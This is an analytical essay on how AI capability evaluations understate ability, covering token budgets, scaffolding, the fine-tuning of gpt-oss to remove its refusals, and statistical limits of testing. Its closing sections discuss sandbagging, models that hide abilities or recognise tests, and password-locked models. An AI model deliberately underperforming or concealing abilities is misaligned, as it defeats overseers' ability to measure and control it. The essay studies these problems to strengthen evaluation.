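*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) analysed fourteen post-training enhancements, from better prompts to fine-tuning, to estimate how large such gaps usually are from more than one striking case.

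Researchers had measured these techniques on different benchmarks, and ten points on a maths test aren't comparable with ten points on a reading test. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted every improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computing C and then applies the technique. Let C′ be the amount of computing it would have taken to train a model that did equally well without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is

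C′ / C

For example, Toolformer is a fairly small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It did better than GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, although training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute. On those benchmarks, the tools therefore helped as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as Toolformer's original training.

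Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But some of the techniques made the model much more expensive to run. Asking a model to think step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, but made each answer about ten times as expensive. Having a second model rate 100 candidate answers and submit the best had a gain of more than 26 on a maths benchmark, but made the model 200 times as expensive to run.

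These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and put little confidence in any single figure. The gains also vary by task. One fine-tuning method had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks. The survey covered only ordinary benchmarks, so it supports the general claim that cheap techniques can matter a lot but doesn't show how much they add to a dangerous ability.

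Because enhancing a model costs little, many organisations can afford to do it, though very few can afford to train a leading model. Davidson and colleagues concluded that a model may become more dangerous after its release, and suggested allowing for this with a safety margin.

The 2023 figures don't apply to today's models. Developers now train step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release, so the models already have much of this gain when testing begins.

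### Larger token budgets

More recent research has focused on the token budget. Until late 2025, a bigger budget rarely changed the result of a hacking test, because agents lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from a mistake. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that this had changed. The institute worked with Irregular, which also tests models for hacking ability, and allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, at an average cost of around $10. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Models released in November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens than older models did.

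Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a difference that could take it past a capability threshold. That gain of 25 percentage points required 25 times as many tokens, so under the same pattern another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

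The institute cautioned that the tasks were all in cybersecurity, that there were too few attempts to estimate exact success rates, and that it couldn't fully separate the scaffolding's contribution from the model's.

A later paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), covers more than hacking. The team, mostly from UK AISI, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They added earlier results from two of the institute's hacking tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven.

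The researchers made three deliberately simple changes to the usual way of testing. First, they allowed between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt on the five main benchmarks. Second, whenever the transcript grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary and continued. Third, the model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, though a separate model ended the attempt if three answers in a row were essentially the same. In half of the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was right (or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned). In the other half, it was told only that its answer had been saved.

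The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the highest level usually used for each benchmark. The last column shows how much the score rose when the best submission counted instead of the first. Resubmitting uses tokens, so the two gains overlap and can't be added together.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget and tested budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget (points) | Gain from resubmitting (points) |
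|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical advice | 16,000 and 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

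The gains in software are small mostly because the usual token budgets are already large. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, starts from a lower baseline and reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because McFadyen and colleagues used only twelve problems, and some of them may have been in the newer models' training data.

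HealthBench is the exception. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, although the study allowed them more than 600 times as many. McFadyen and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The questions may depend on what a model knows, so that thinking for longer doesn't help. The automatic marker may fail to give better answers higher scores. Or the scaffolding may not suit the task. A funder would respond differently to each, since only the last calls for better elicitation, while a poor marker calls for a better test.

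### Where the curves flatten

A score that is still rising when the tokens run out is only a lower bound. To judge whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget. If y(B) is the score with a budget of B tokens, the rate of improvement at the limit is

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The rate is the number of points the score would gain from a tenfold increase in tokens if it kept rising at the same pace. A model that went from 60% to 61% when the number of tokens doubled would have a rate of 3.3. The researchers treated any rate below 1 as flat.

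By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the institute's 71 hacking puzzles at 50 million. So these studies probably understate how well the models can hack, even with their large budgets.

The other hacking test, The Last Ones, is a single simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The models could use up to 100 million tokens, and three of the five were still improving at the end of that budget. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. A tester therefore has to look at how high a model's score is, as well as whether it has stopped rising.

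### Newer models and larger budgets

With the largest budgets, newer models did better than older ones on most benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if every later model beats every earlier one and 0 if there is no pattern. The correlation was 0.94 for the hacking puzzles, 0.87 for TerminalBench and FrontierMath, and 0.73 for Humanity's Last Exam, but only 0.07 for HealthBench.

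A model with a higher final score doesn't necessarily gain more from each extra token, since it may have been ahead from the start. The researchers therefore also measured how steeply each model's score rose with extra tokens once it had begun to solve tasks. Newer models' scores rose clearly more steeply on the hacking puzzles, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but the relationship was weak or absent on the other three benchmarks. The common claim that newer models benefit more from large budgets is therefore strongly supported for hacking, but much less so as a general rule.

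Most of the improvement between model generations came from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Newer models also used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, but this contributed less to the improvement. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

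The tester's effort can change a headline figure greatly. The institute estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. The best recent models reached about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. A government that had tracked hacking ability with a fixed, small budget would have underestimated both the danger and how fast it was growing.

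Part of the reason is that longer jobs take more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from a model using more compute on the same task, relative to the cost of human labour. If an agent is working at a reasonable cost but runs out of tokens halfway through a 20-hour job, the test stopped it too early, and raising the limit is an obvious correction. If it succeeds only by spending far more than a human expert would charge, the higher score is mainly relevant to the risk from well-funded attackers.

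### Feedback and repeated attempts

Extra tokens and attempts help most when someone can tell which answers are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it wasn't. The gap was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmitting added 16.0 points with this feedback and 12.7 without it, perhaps because a model can run its own code and see whether it works.

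McFadyen and colleagues say that telling the model whether it is right is most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. A hacker usually gets this feedback, because an exploit either works or fails. Someone following a model's advice in a biology lab might wait weeks for a result and still not know which step went wrong.

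They counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. Scores fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. A novice who couldn't recognise the good answer would get less help than the main figures suggest.

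McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they split the same total budget among ten shorter, independent attempts and counted the best one. The average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, because each maths problem needs a long attempt. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget.

Counting the best of many attempts can also overstate a model's ability, because some attempts succeed by luck. *The Capability Frontier*, which covers 21 models and 16 ordinary benchmarks, corrects for this and for the opposite error of relying on a single run. With both corrections, several models between them still had an error rate 82% lower than that of the best single model on each benchmark, at the same cost. This result is more relevant to an attacker who can switch between models than to a developer deciding whether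 to release one.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

A larger budget doesn't change the model itself, but OpenAI did modify gpt-oss to test it before releasing it in August 2025. Anyone can download and modify gpt-oss, so its refusals offer little protection. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They imitated an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not have trained such a model from scratch.

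OpenAI researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general ability did not suffer. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles, with access to a command line and a browser.

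In biology, the released version scored zero on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer them. The modified version did better than the experts, who scored about 20%. Most of the improvement came from removing the refusals and from the browser. The more specialised effort achieved less, since the model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols, despite data made for that purpose. It also didn't help to have many copies answer a question and take the most popular answer. That method uses more computing without requiring the tester to know which answer is right.

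The training made almost no difference in hacking. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version succeeded without hints in a simulated network. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. It also had little use for the browser, which it didn't try in 74% of its attempts. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up and guessing. Training it to imitate a stronger model's successes didn't help, and letting it choose between several possible actions at each step helped only slightly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set.

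OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. This conclusion contributed to the decision to release the model. It is one of the clearer cases of a developer basing a release on strong elicitation instead of on how the finished product behaved.

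The study by Wallace and colleagues is weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general. They describe their training dataset as fairly small and their scaffolding as simple, and they accept that more elaborate scaffolding might have improved the results. They also tested only one model, which was less capable than the best models of its time. The same training might improve a 2026 model much more, or much less if its developer had already trained it extensively on similar tasks.

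### Gaps closed by spending and gaps closed by method

There is strong evidence that weak elicitation understates ability, at least for hacking. Project Naptime, the budget studies and The Last Ones all measured skills that an attacker could use, although in simplified exercises. The direct evidence for biology is much more limited. It consists of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, and most of those tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. HealthBench measures medical advice, so the plateau in its scores is little evidence of whether a larger budget would help someone make a weapon. The gains in mathematics, software and general knowledge were all on ordinary benchmarks.

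The case for research into elicitation methods is less straightforward. In 2024 the gap in hacking scores closed because Glazunov and Brand designed a better way to test. By 2026 much of the remaining gap closed when UK AISI raised a limit. The institute also needed a way to summarise long transcripts, but McFadyen and colleagues used the default one in Inspect, the institute's free testing software. Any company can copy this today, so for one that wants a more accurate hacking score, paying for more and longer test runs looks like a better use of money than a new research programme.

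McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of benchmark results and found no stated token limit in 69% of them. When a model failed in those results, readers can't tell whether it lacked the ability or ran out of tokens. Testers could fix this just by reporting the limit.

A defender of elicitation research could rightly reply that discovering which limit mattered was itself research into method. The money was well spent, but it paid for a few studies by a government institute and its partners, which is much less than the large investment in dispute. Everyone else can now use the result for free.

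A better reply is that testers can't keep raising the limit forever. If each doubling of the budget adds the same amount to the score, a rich attacker will eventually be able to afford a budget that testers can't. Testers would then need a reliable way to predict performance at large budgets from cheaper runs. UK AISI is working on this, and on finding the smallest budget at which a model stops solving new tasks. Spending more on tests won't solve either problem, because both are problems of method.

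Skill also matters more where feedback is slow. In biology, OpenAI got its gains by changing the model and its tools, while having more copies answer the same question added nothing. Testers in such fields need expert data, access to a version of the model without refusals, and some substitute for the quick check a hacker gets by running an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues found in a small pilot that another model could often pick the better answers on some benchmarks, which suggests that a model might provide that substitute. Still, removing refusals and adding a browser are established techniques. The specialised training was the new and difficult part of OpenAI's work, and it seems to have contributed the least in biology.

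None of these studies makes the comparison needed to settle how much the tester's effort matters. Two groups of testers would run a current model on the same dangerous tasks with the same large budget, one using standard scaffolding and the other adding several months of skilled work on prompts, tools and fine-tuning. If the second group did little better, there would be a strong case for spending the money on tests. If it did much better, today's large-budget scores would understate what models can do, and only better methods could close the gap. McFadyen and colleagues call their figures a conservative lower bound because they used one simple scaffold for every task. Nobody yet knows how far above that bound a determined team would get, and it would be worth paying for this comparison before committing to a much larger programme.

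## The objection that testing cannot prove a model safe

The evidence on budgets and scaffolding can also support an argument against capability testing. If better tools and more tokens keep uncovering new abilities, a low score may only mean that the tester stopped too soon. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that more thorough testing can't solve this problem as long as testers judge models by their behaviour.

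### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model breaks into a test server, it can break into servers of that kind, whatever later tests find. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it the wrong tools, too few tokens or too little training. To rule out the tester's mistakes, someone would have to show that no further effort would help, and Barnett and Thiergart say there is no principled method for doing so. But a developer who releases a model on the grounds that it can't do something dangerous needs an upper bound, which no number of these tests can provide.

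Barnett and Thiergart cite Project Naptime as an example. They also point out that a model can pick up a skill from material in its prompt, with no further training. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task may look safe but still succeed once someone puts the right examples in its prompt.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a version of the asymmetry mathematically. Behavioural tests can show that a model distinguishes two inputs, because a model that can't tell them apart has no way to fake the distinction. Unless the model cooperates, though, tests can't show that it fails to distinguish them, because a model that can tell them apart can answer as if it couldn't. The proof covers what a model could conceal in principle, and gives no probability that a real model would do so or could work out which answers would fool the tester.

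A test that finds no dangerous capability still provides some evidence of safety. Barnett and Thiergart write only that such a result isn't strong evidence on its own. If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, a clean result from a test that catches one dangerous model in ten lowers that chance only to 18%, compared with 2.4% for the 90% test in the earlier example. Both tests give only a lower bound on the model's capabilities, but the 90% test is far more informative.

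### The assumptions a developer would have to declare

*Declare and Justify* (2024), a companion paper by Barnett and Thiergart, proposes that regulators require any developer relying on evaluations to publish the assumptions behind them and justify each one to outside experts. A developer that couldn't justify them would have to halt development. For example, a developer using evaluations to show that its model couldn't help criminals break into a hospital's computer network would have to justify the assumptions behind those evaluations.

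The developer first has to assume that it has considered every relevant threat. If it tests only whether the model can find software bugs, it will miss the risk that criminals use the model to impersonate the IT department and talk a nurse into revealing a password. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might justify this assumption for human misuse, with help from people who know how criminals work.

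It also has to assume that a model that fails its proxy tasks would fail at the real attack too. A model that can't solve a set of hacking puzzles, for example, might still get into the hospital by trying leaked passwords on every machine. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes this as a widespread problem. Most evaluations are designed to compare models reproducibly under simplified conditions, while a risk estimate has to account for attackers who adapt and attacks with many steps.

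The third assumption is that elicitation was adequate. This assumption would fail for UK AISI's model that kept submitting an apology instead of solving the puzzle, because nobody had established what it could do when it attempted the task. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is really a claim about a test configuration. The hospital's insurer, for example, would want to know which tools the model had, how many attempts it made and whether anyone had removed its refusals.

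Claims about future models need further assumptions. A developer might argue that its next model will be safe because the current one can't yet move between machines in a simulated network, and it expects this precursor ability to appear before the ability to carry out a whole attack. This argument works only if the precursor is necessary for the attack, testers can elicit it, and the gap between the two abilities is long enough for a test to fall within it. If the gap is three months and the developer tests every six months, it may get no warning. Both abilities could also appear together, for instance if better memory for long tasks made both possible. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some sequences are predictable, since a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they think nobody can yet rigorously justify the general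 assumption that precursors appear first. The developer would also have to track everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms, and show that it can use this information to forecast accurately.

Better elicitation addresses only some of these assumptions. If a developer is 90% confident in each of the three assumptions about its existing model, and they are independent, it can be only 73% confident in all three. Perfect elicitation would raise this to 81%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the same reasoning in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* to part of an argument that a model couldn't be misused for hacking. That part had seven components, each of which needed 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. They note that several separate arguments for the same claim might give more confidence than one chain. Still, funding only elicitation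 may leave threat modelling or invalid proxies as the weakest part of the case.

### A low enough probability

The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that a developer can justify releasing a model without proof of safety if the chance that it is dangerous is low enough. How low depends on the harm a dangerous model would do and what would be lost by restricting a harmless one. In the earlier worked example, the developer should release the model once that chance falls below 10%.

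Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares red-team evaluations with drug trials. Early regulators took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence that a drug was safe. After disasters such as thalidomide, they kept using trials but began to require ones large enough to support the claims that companies based on them.

Kaur also shows that tests can give a limited upper bound on how often a model produces harmful output. If a model produces none on 520 independent prompts, a tester can be 95% confident that its rate on such prompts is below 0.57%. But the bound covers only similar prompts put to the model in the same way. An attacker who fine-tunes the model or writes much cleverer prompts could get a very different rate.

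How strong the evidence must be depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as not, and who regards an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as a needless delay. To justify release, a clean result would have to reduce the odds of danger a hundredfold. A test with no false alarms would have to detect 99% of dangerous models to do that, so the reply works only if the test is very good and the regulator knows it is.

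### When nobody knows the detection rate

Suppose again that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, but the developer thinks its test is equally likely to have a detection rate of 90% or 30%. A dangerous model would pass 10% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, which averages 40%. Out of 100 such models, 8 of the 20 dangerous ones would pass, along with all 80 harmless ones. The chance of danger after a clean result is therefore 8/88, or about 9%, compared with 2.4% if the detection rate were known to be 90%.

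With the same costs as before (100 for releasing a dangerous model and 10 for restricting any model), the test has lost most of its value:

| What the developer knows about the detection rate | Chance of danger after a clean result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| It is 90% | 2.4% | 6.2 |
| It is 30% | 14.9% | 0 |
| It is equally likely to be 90% or 30% | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Researchers will find out which before the decision | 2.4% or 14.9% | 3.1 on average |

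In the third row, a clean result is still just enough to justify releasing the model. If the lower possibility were 20% instead of 30%, the chance of danger would be slightly over 10% and the test would be worthless.

The last row shows the value of measuring the detection rate. Half the time, researchers would find that the rate is 90%, and the developer could rely on a clean result. The other half, they would find that it is 30%, and the developer would restrict the model instead of releasing it on weak evidence. The average value rises from 0.8 to 3.1 without any improvement to the test. Raising the detection rate to a known 90% would be worth more, but measuring it achieves a good part of that gain.

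Repeating the test is a poor substitute. If the method were known to detect the ability 60% of the time, two independent clean results would reduce the chance that the model is dangerous to 3.8%. If the detection rate is either 90% or 30%, they reduce it only to 5.9%, because a poor method is likely to miss the ability both times. Kaur also warns against counting a hundred prompts as a hundred trials when an expert bases each one on the response to the last. Together they make up one trial, and a second requires starting again with a different person or random seed.

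### How to measure it

To measure a detection rate, testers need a reference model that they already know has the ability, which Kaur calls a positive control. They run the test on this model and count how often they detect the ability. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. GPT-4 Turbo was an accidental positive control for CyberSecEval 2, because Project Naptime later showed that the model had the ability.

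One control isn't enough to estimate how often a method finds an ability. Even if the method finds it in nine out of ten reference models, an estimated rate of 90%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. The lower end is almost exactly the break-even point in the worked example. With 18 out of 20, the interval runs from 68% to 99%, so the developer could be reasonably confident that the test was worth using.

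Twenty suitable models may be hard to find, particularly for an ability that only the newest models might have. These models must also hide the ability, or fail to show it, in the same ways as the model under test. If the model under test recognises the test and behaves differently, the measured rate will be too high. A rate measured for hacking may also be of little use in biology. These are problems with elicitation methods, and running the existing tests more often won't solve them.

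### Bounds on human attackers

Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception to their argument, and it matters a great deal in practice. When the danger is a person misusing the model, testers need to find only what that person could get it to do, rather than everything it can do.

Redwood Research bases human-bounding elicitation on this idea, and justifies it by comparing the testers' skill, numbers and resources with the attackers'. Its 100 contractors keep their advantage over lone terrorists even when outsiders publish better methods, because the contractors can read the same research. Testers might also be able to fine-tune the model or use a version without refusals, while the public can only send it messages that the developer monitors.

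This gives an upper bound on what a specified attacker could do with the model. For example, a developer might conclude that nobody with ordinary access, less than $100,000 and less than six months could use the model to break into the hospital. The developer can support this conclusion with ordinary evidence about people and money, which could not support a claim about everything the model could ever do.

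The comparison can still be wrong. Ordinary users have often found ways around a new model's refusals within days of its release, even though the developer had already looked for them. A thousand people trying odd ideas may find a trick that a smaller, more skilled team missed. The testers therefore have to outmatch all the likely attackers combined, as Redwood's contractors do, not just the best one.

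### States and public weights

The comparison is much weaker when the attacker is a state. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a state may have more money and specialists than the testers, and that its abilities are classified, so the testers don't know what they have to match. A state may also steal the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run or modify the model. The testers' special access would then no longer be an advantage. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart suggested that skilled attackers might not bother with models that were no better than people. That is less reassuring now that OpenAI has classed Astra at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

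A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict access if the results get worse. If it publishes the weights, any attacker can fine-tune the model and the developer can't withdraw it, so the tests before release have to be good enough to cover whatever attackers do later.

OpenAI tried to address this objection when it released gpt-oss. Its model card said that testing should cover a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Wallace and colleagues therefore imitated a specific kind of attacker. They acknowledged that they might have missed something, because their training data included no previously unknown software flaws and did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A richer or more patient attacker could add both to the training data.

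Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open models, and found one that scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. When a comparable model is already available, releasing another adds little danger, so the comparison partly avoids the need for an absolute upper bound. But they warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

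*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer who can't put an upper limit on the capabilities others will elicit has reason to restrict access. It also argues that developers should publish their results as lower bounds, report the elicitation conditions, and pay particular attention to elicitation before releasing open weights.

### What the model itself might do

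Redwood Research's generalisation-bounding elicitation aims to put a bound on what a model can do when it acts on its own. This is harder than bounding what a human attacker can do with the model, because testers have to come close to the model's true limit rather than just outmatch the attacker.

Testers may not know which abilities to look for. A model might recognise the owner of an anonymous account from their writing style, and a hurried tester would be unlikely to demonstrate this ability or even think of it. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that has also learned from genetic data and notices a biological threat that experts have missed. Fine-tuning can't reliably bring out such abilities, because testers have no examples to train on.

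Some abilities may also appear only during long use. Redwood describes a hypothetical model that keeps learning over a month of work, although its developer has trained it only on tasks lasting days. A short test wouldn't reveal this ability, and the developer might not be able to train the model to display it. The model might also underperform deliberately, which would make even a well-designed test misleading.

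Redwood doesn't think these difficulties make elicitation hopeless, and regards its effectiveness as a messy empirical question. But the argument that testers are more skilled and better funded than lone criminals doesn't help here, so ruling out misuse by amateurs doesn't rule out danger from the model itself.

### Safety margins

A developer can allow for some of this uncertainty with a safety margin, by acting before a model's measured score reaches the dangerous level. Barnett and Thiergart support a version of this, conservative "red lines" at which a developer must halt until it can make a better case for safety. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for margins. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers must quantify the margin, taking into account any previous gaps or limitations in their evaluations.

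A margin is only as reliable as the estimate of the elicitation gap behind it. In UK AISI's example, a larger token budget raised a model's success rate from 5% to 30%, so a margin of ten percentage points on the lower figure would have been much too small. A margin of fifty points would have been safe, but it might have led the developer to restrict many harmless models.

Better methodology can therefore be valuable even if it never finds a model's true limit. Developers mostly have to guess how large a safety margin to use unless researchers know how much skilled teams can improve on a standard method. A developer can use a small margin if those teams rarely improve on it by more than ten points, but needs a large one if improvements of forty points are common.

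### Tests that elicit too much

Testers can also make the opposite mistake of eliciting more than any real attacker could. To get a high hacking score, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle. Wallace and colleagues thought this might be feasible for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws. On a live network, the repeated failures would probably deter an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed. A score that is realistic for searching public code could therefore greatly exaggerate what an attacker could do on a live network.

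A related problem is that fine-tuning may teach the model a skill it didn't have. Redwood Research notes that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably be trained to behave harmfully whenever "2024" appeared in its prompt. The result would show very little about what the model would have done without that training. Whether taught skills should count depends on the threat. If the weights are published, they should count, because a well-funded attacker could do the same training. They count for much less if the threat is a novice who can only send the model messages, or a model acting on its own.

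Over-elicitation turns harmless models into false alarms. Let d be the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the probability that the test flags a harmless model. A clean result then multiplies the odds of danger by

(1 − d) / (1 − f)

If d and f are both 90%, this ratio is 1 and the result provides no evidence. Kaur argues that a high success rate at eliciting harm does not count in a method's favor if the method would have succeeded just as often on safe models.

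False alarms also directly reduce a test's value. If the 90% test in the worked example also flags 30% of harmless models, the developer restricts 24 of the 80 harmless ones at a cost of 10 each, and the test's value falls from 6.2 to 3.8. If it flags more than 77.5% of them, the test is worthless.

More aggressive elicitation is therefore not always better. If extra elicitation raises the detection rate from 75% to 90% but also makes the test flag more than about 34% of harmless models, the developer would be better off with the weaker test, which flags none of them. Barnett and Thiergart expect that when an evaluation finds danger, developers will be under pressure to dismiss the result because the science is immature. A record of false alarms would make such results easier to dismiss.

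When the harm from a missed danger is very large, it makes sense to accept more false alarms. But testers should still separate what the model did with realistic effort from what it did with extraordinary effort. Decision-makers, rather than testers, can then choose how cautious to be.

### Whether better science can close the gap

Apollo Research uses "evals gap" to mean the difference between the evaluations that exist and those needed for important decisions. Its claim that more investment could close the gap led to debate among people interested in evaluations.

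Sceptics asked why anyone was confident that good enough evaluations were possible even in principle, since needing them doesn't make them possible. They argued that showing a model will never do something, whatever methods people later invent, would require something close to a complete science of AI. They expected progress to bring more tests, a library of good prompting and fine-tuning methods, and better forecasts of future improvements. Experts could then judge that the risk was probably below some threshold. The sceptics agreed that this would be worth having, but they wouldn't call the elicitation problem solved.

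Defenders of elicitation gave up the strict guarantee and aimed for a probabilistic forecast. Testers might record how much money, labour and computing they had used on elicitation and predict what ten or a hundred times as much would achieve. They could express this as a range and treat the model as dangerous if the top of the range crossed a threshold. They would learn how wide to make the range by checking old predictions against later results. This would be much more useful to regulators than a single score, though predicting the effect of methods that nobody has invented yet will always be less certain than predicting the effect of more resources.

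Testers can make such forecasts if extra elicitation effort brings steady, diminishing gains and a new scaffold rarely doubles the performance of a well-tested model, because they can then estimate what they have missed. If new methods often make models many times better, and help some models far more than others, any forecast that accounts for this will have a range too wide to be useful. Nobody in the debate claimed to know which was true.

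The evidence on whether gains from elicitation can be forecast is mixed. In UK AISI's hacking tests, performance rose steadily with larger token budgets, and a forecaster could use that pattern. But extrapolating from more attempts at the original test would not have predicted the jump in Project Naptime's results. Jumps of that size may be rarer with current models, but nobody has checked this systematically for dangerous abilities.

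This gives sceptics a reason to support some of the research. If elicitation turns out to be unpredictable, developers will have much less excuse for relying on clean test results, and governments will have stronger grounds for demanding other protections. It would be better to find this out before a very dangerous model arrives. However, a series of experiments to test this would cost far less than a permanent programme that assumes elicitation is predictable.

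Barnett and Thiergart's objection does not defeat the case for elicitation research, and they count better elicitation methods among the benefits of running evaluations. A narrower objection still holds, which is that finding no dangerous ability in a test can't justify releasing a potentially catastrophic model unless someone has measured how often the test detects that ability for the relevant kind of attacker. Better research could plausibly meet this objection for misuse by amateurs. No one yet has a convincing way to meet it for misuse by states, models with published weights, or models acting on their own, so developers need safeguards that would still work if the tests had missed something.

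## Models that perform below their ability in tests

Better tools and larger token budgets help a model that is trying to succeed, but one that is holding back can still fail with both. The tester may see only an ordinary low score.

A model could sandbag without any plan of its own. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer who tries to remove a dangerous skill may only suppress it. Training a model not to refuse may remove its open refusals but leave underperformance that is harder to notice. A dishonest developer might also train a model to fool its evaluators, much as Volkswagen fitted cars with software that hid their emissions during tests. The most worrying possibility is that a model works out that a high score would bring restrictions and deliberately underperforms to avoid them.

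Researchers know of few natural cases to study. They therefore build models with hidden abilities and see which elicitation methods bring the abilities back.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. They could tell how much of it a method had recovered by comparing the result with the model's performance when given the password.

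The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The hidden abilities were writing code, solving maths problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code.

Supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. When answers were long, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one branch of maths recovered performance in the others, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject where no performance was hidden did little to recover hidden performance in other subjects.

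Demonstrations from a weaker model worked much less well, and performance often stayed far below the true level however many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, because Anthropic had first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which recovered most of the ability to write code and explain mistakes. It did worse in maths, because the locked model's visible attempts contained few correct answers to reward.

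One objection is that a lock added by a little extra training may be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with tiny models locked from the start of training. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount. But a real model might hide an ability in a more complicated way, and a model that had never practised the task might produce even fewer good attempts for reinforcement learning to reward.

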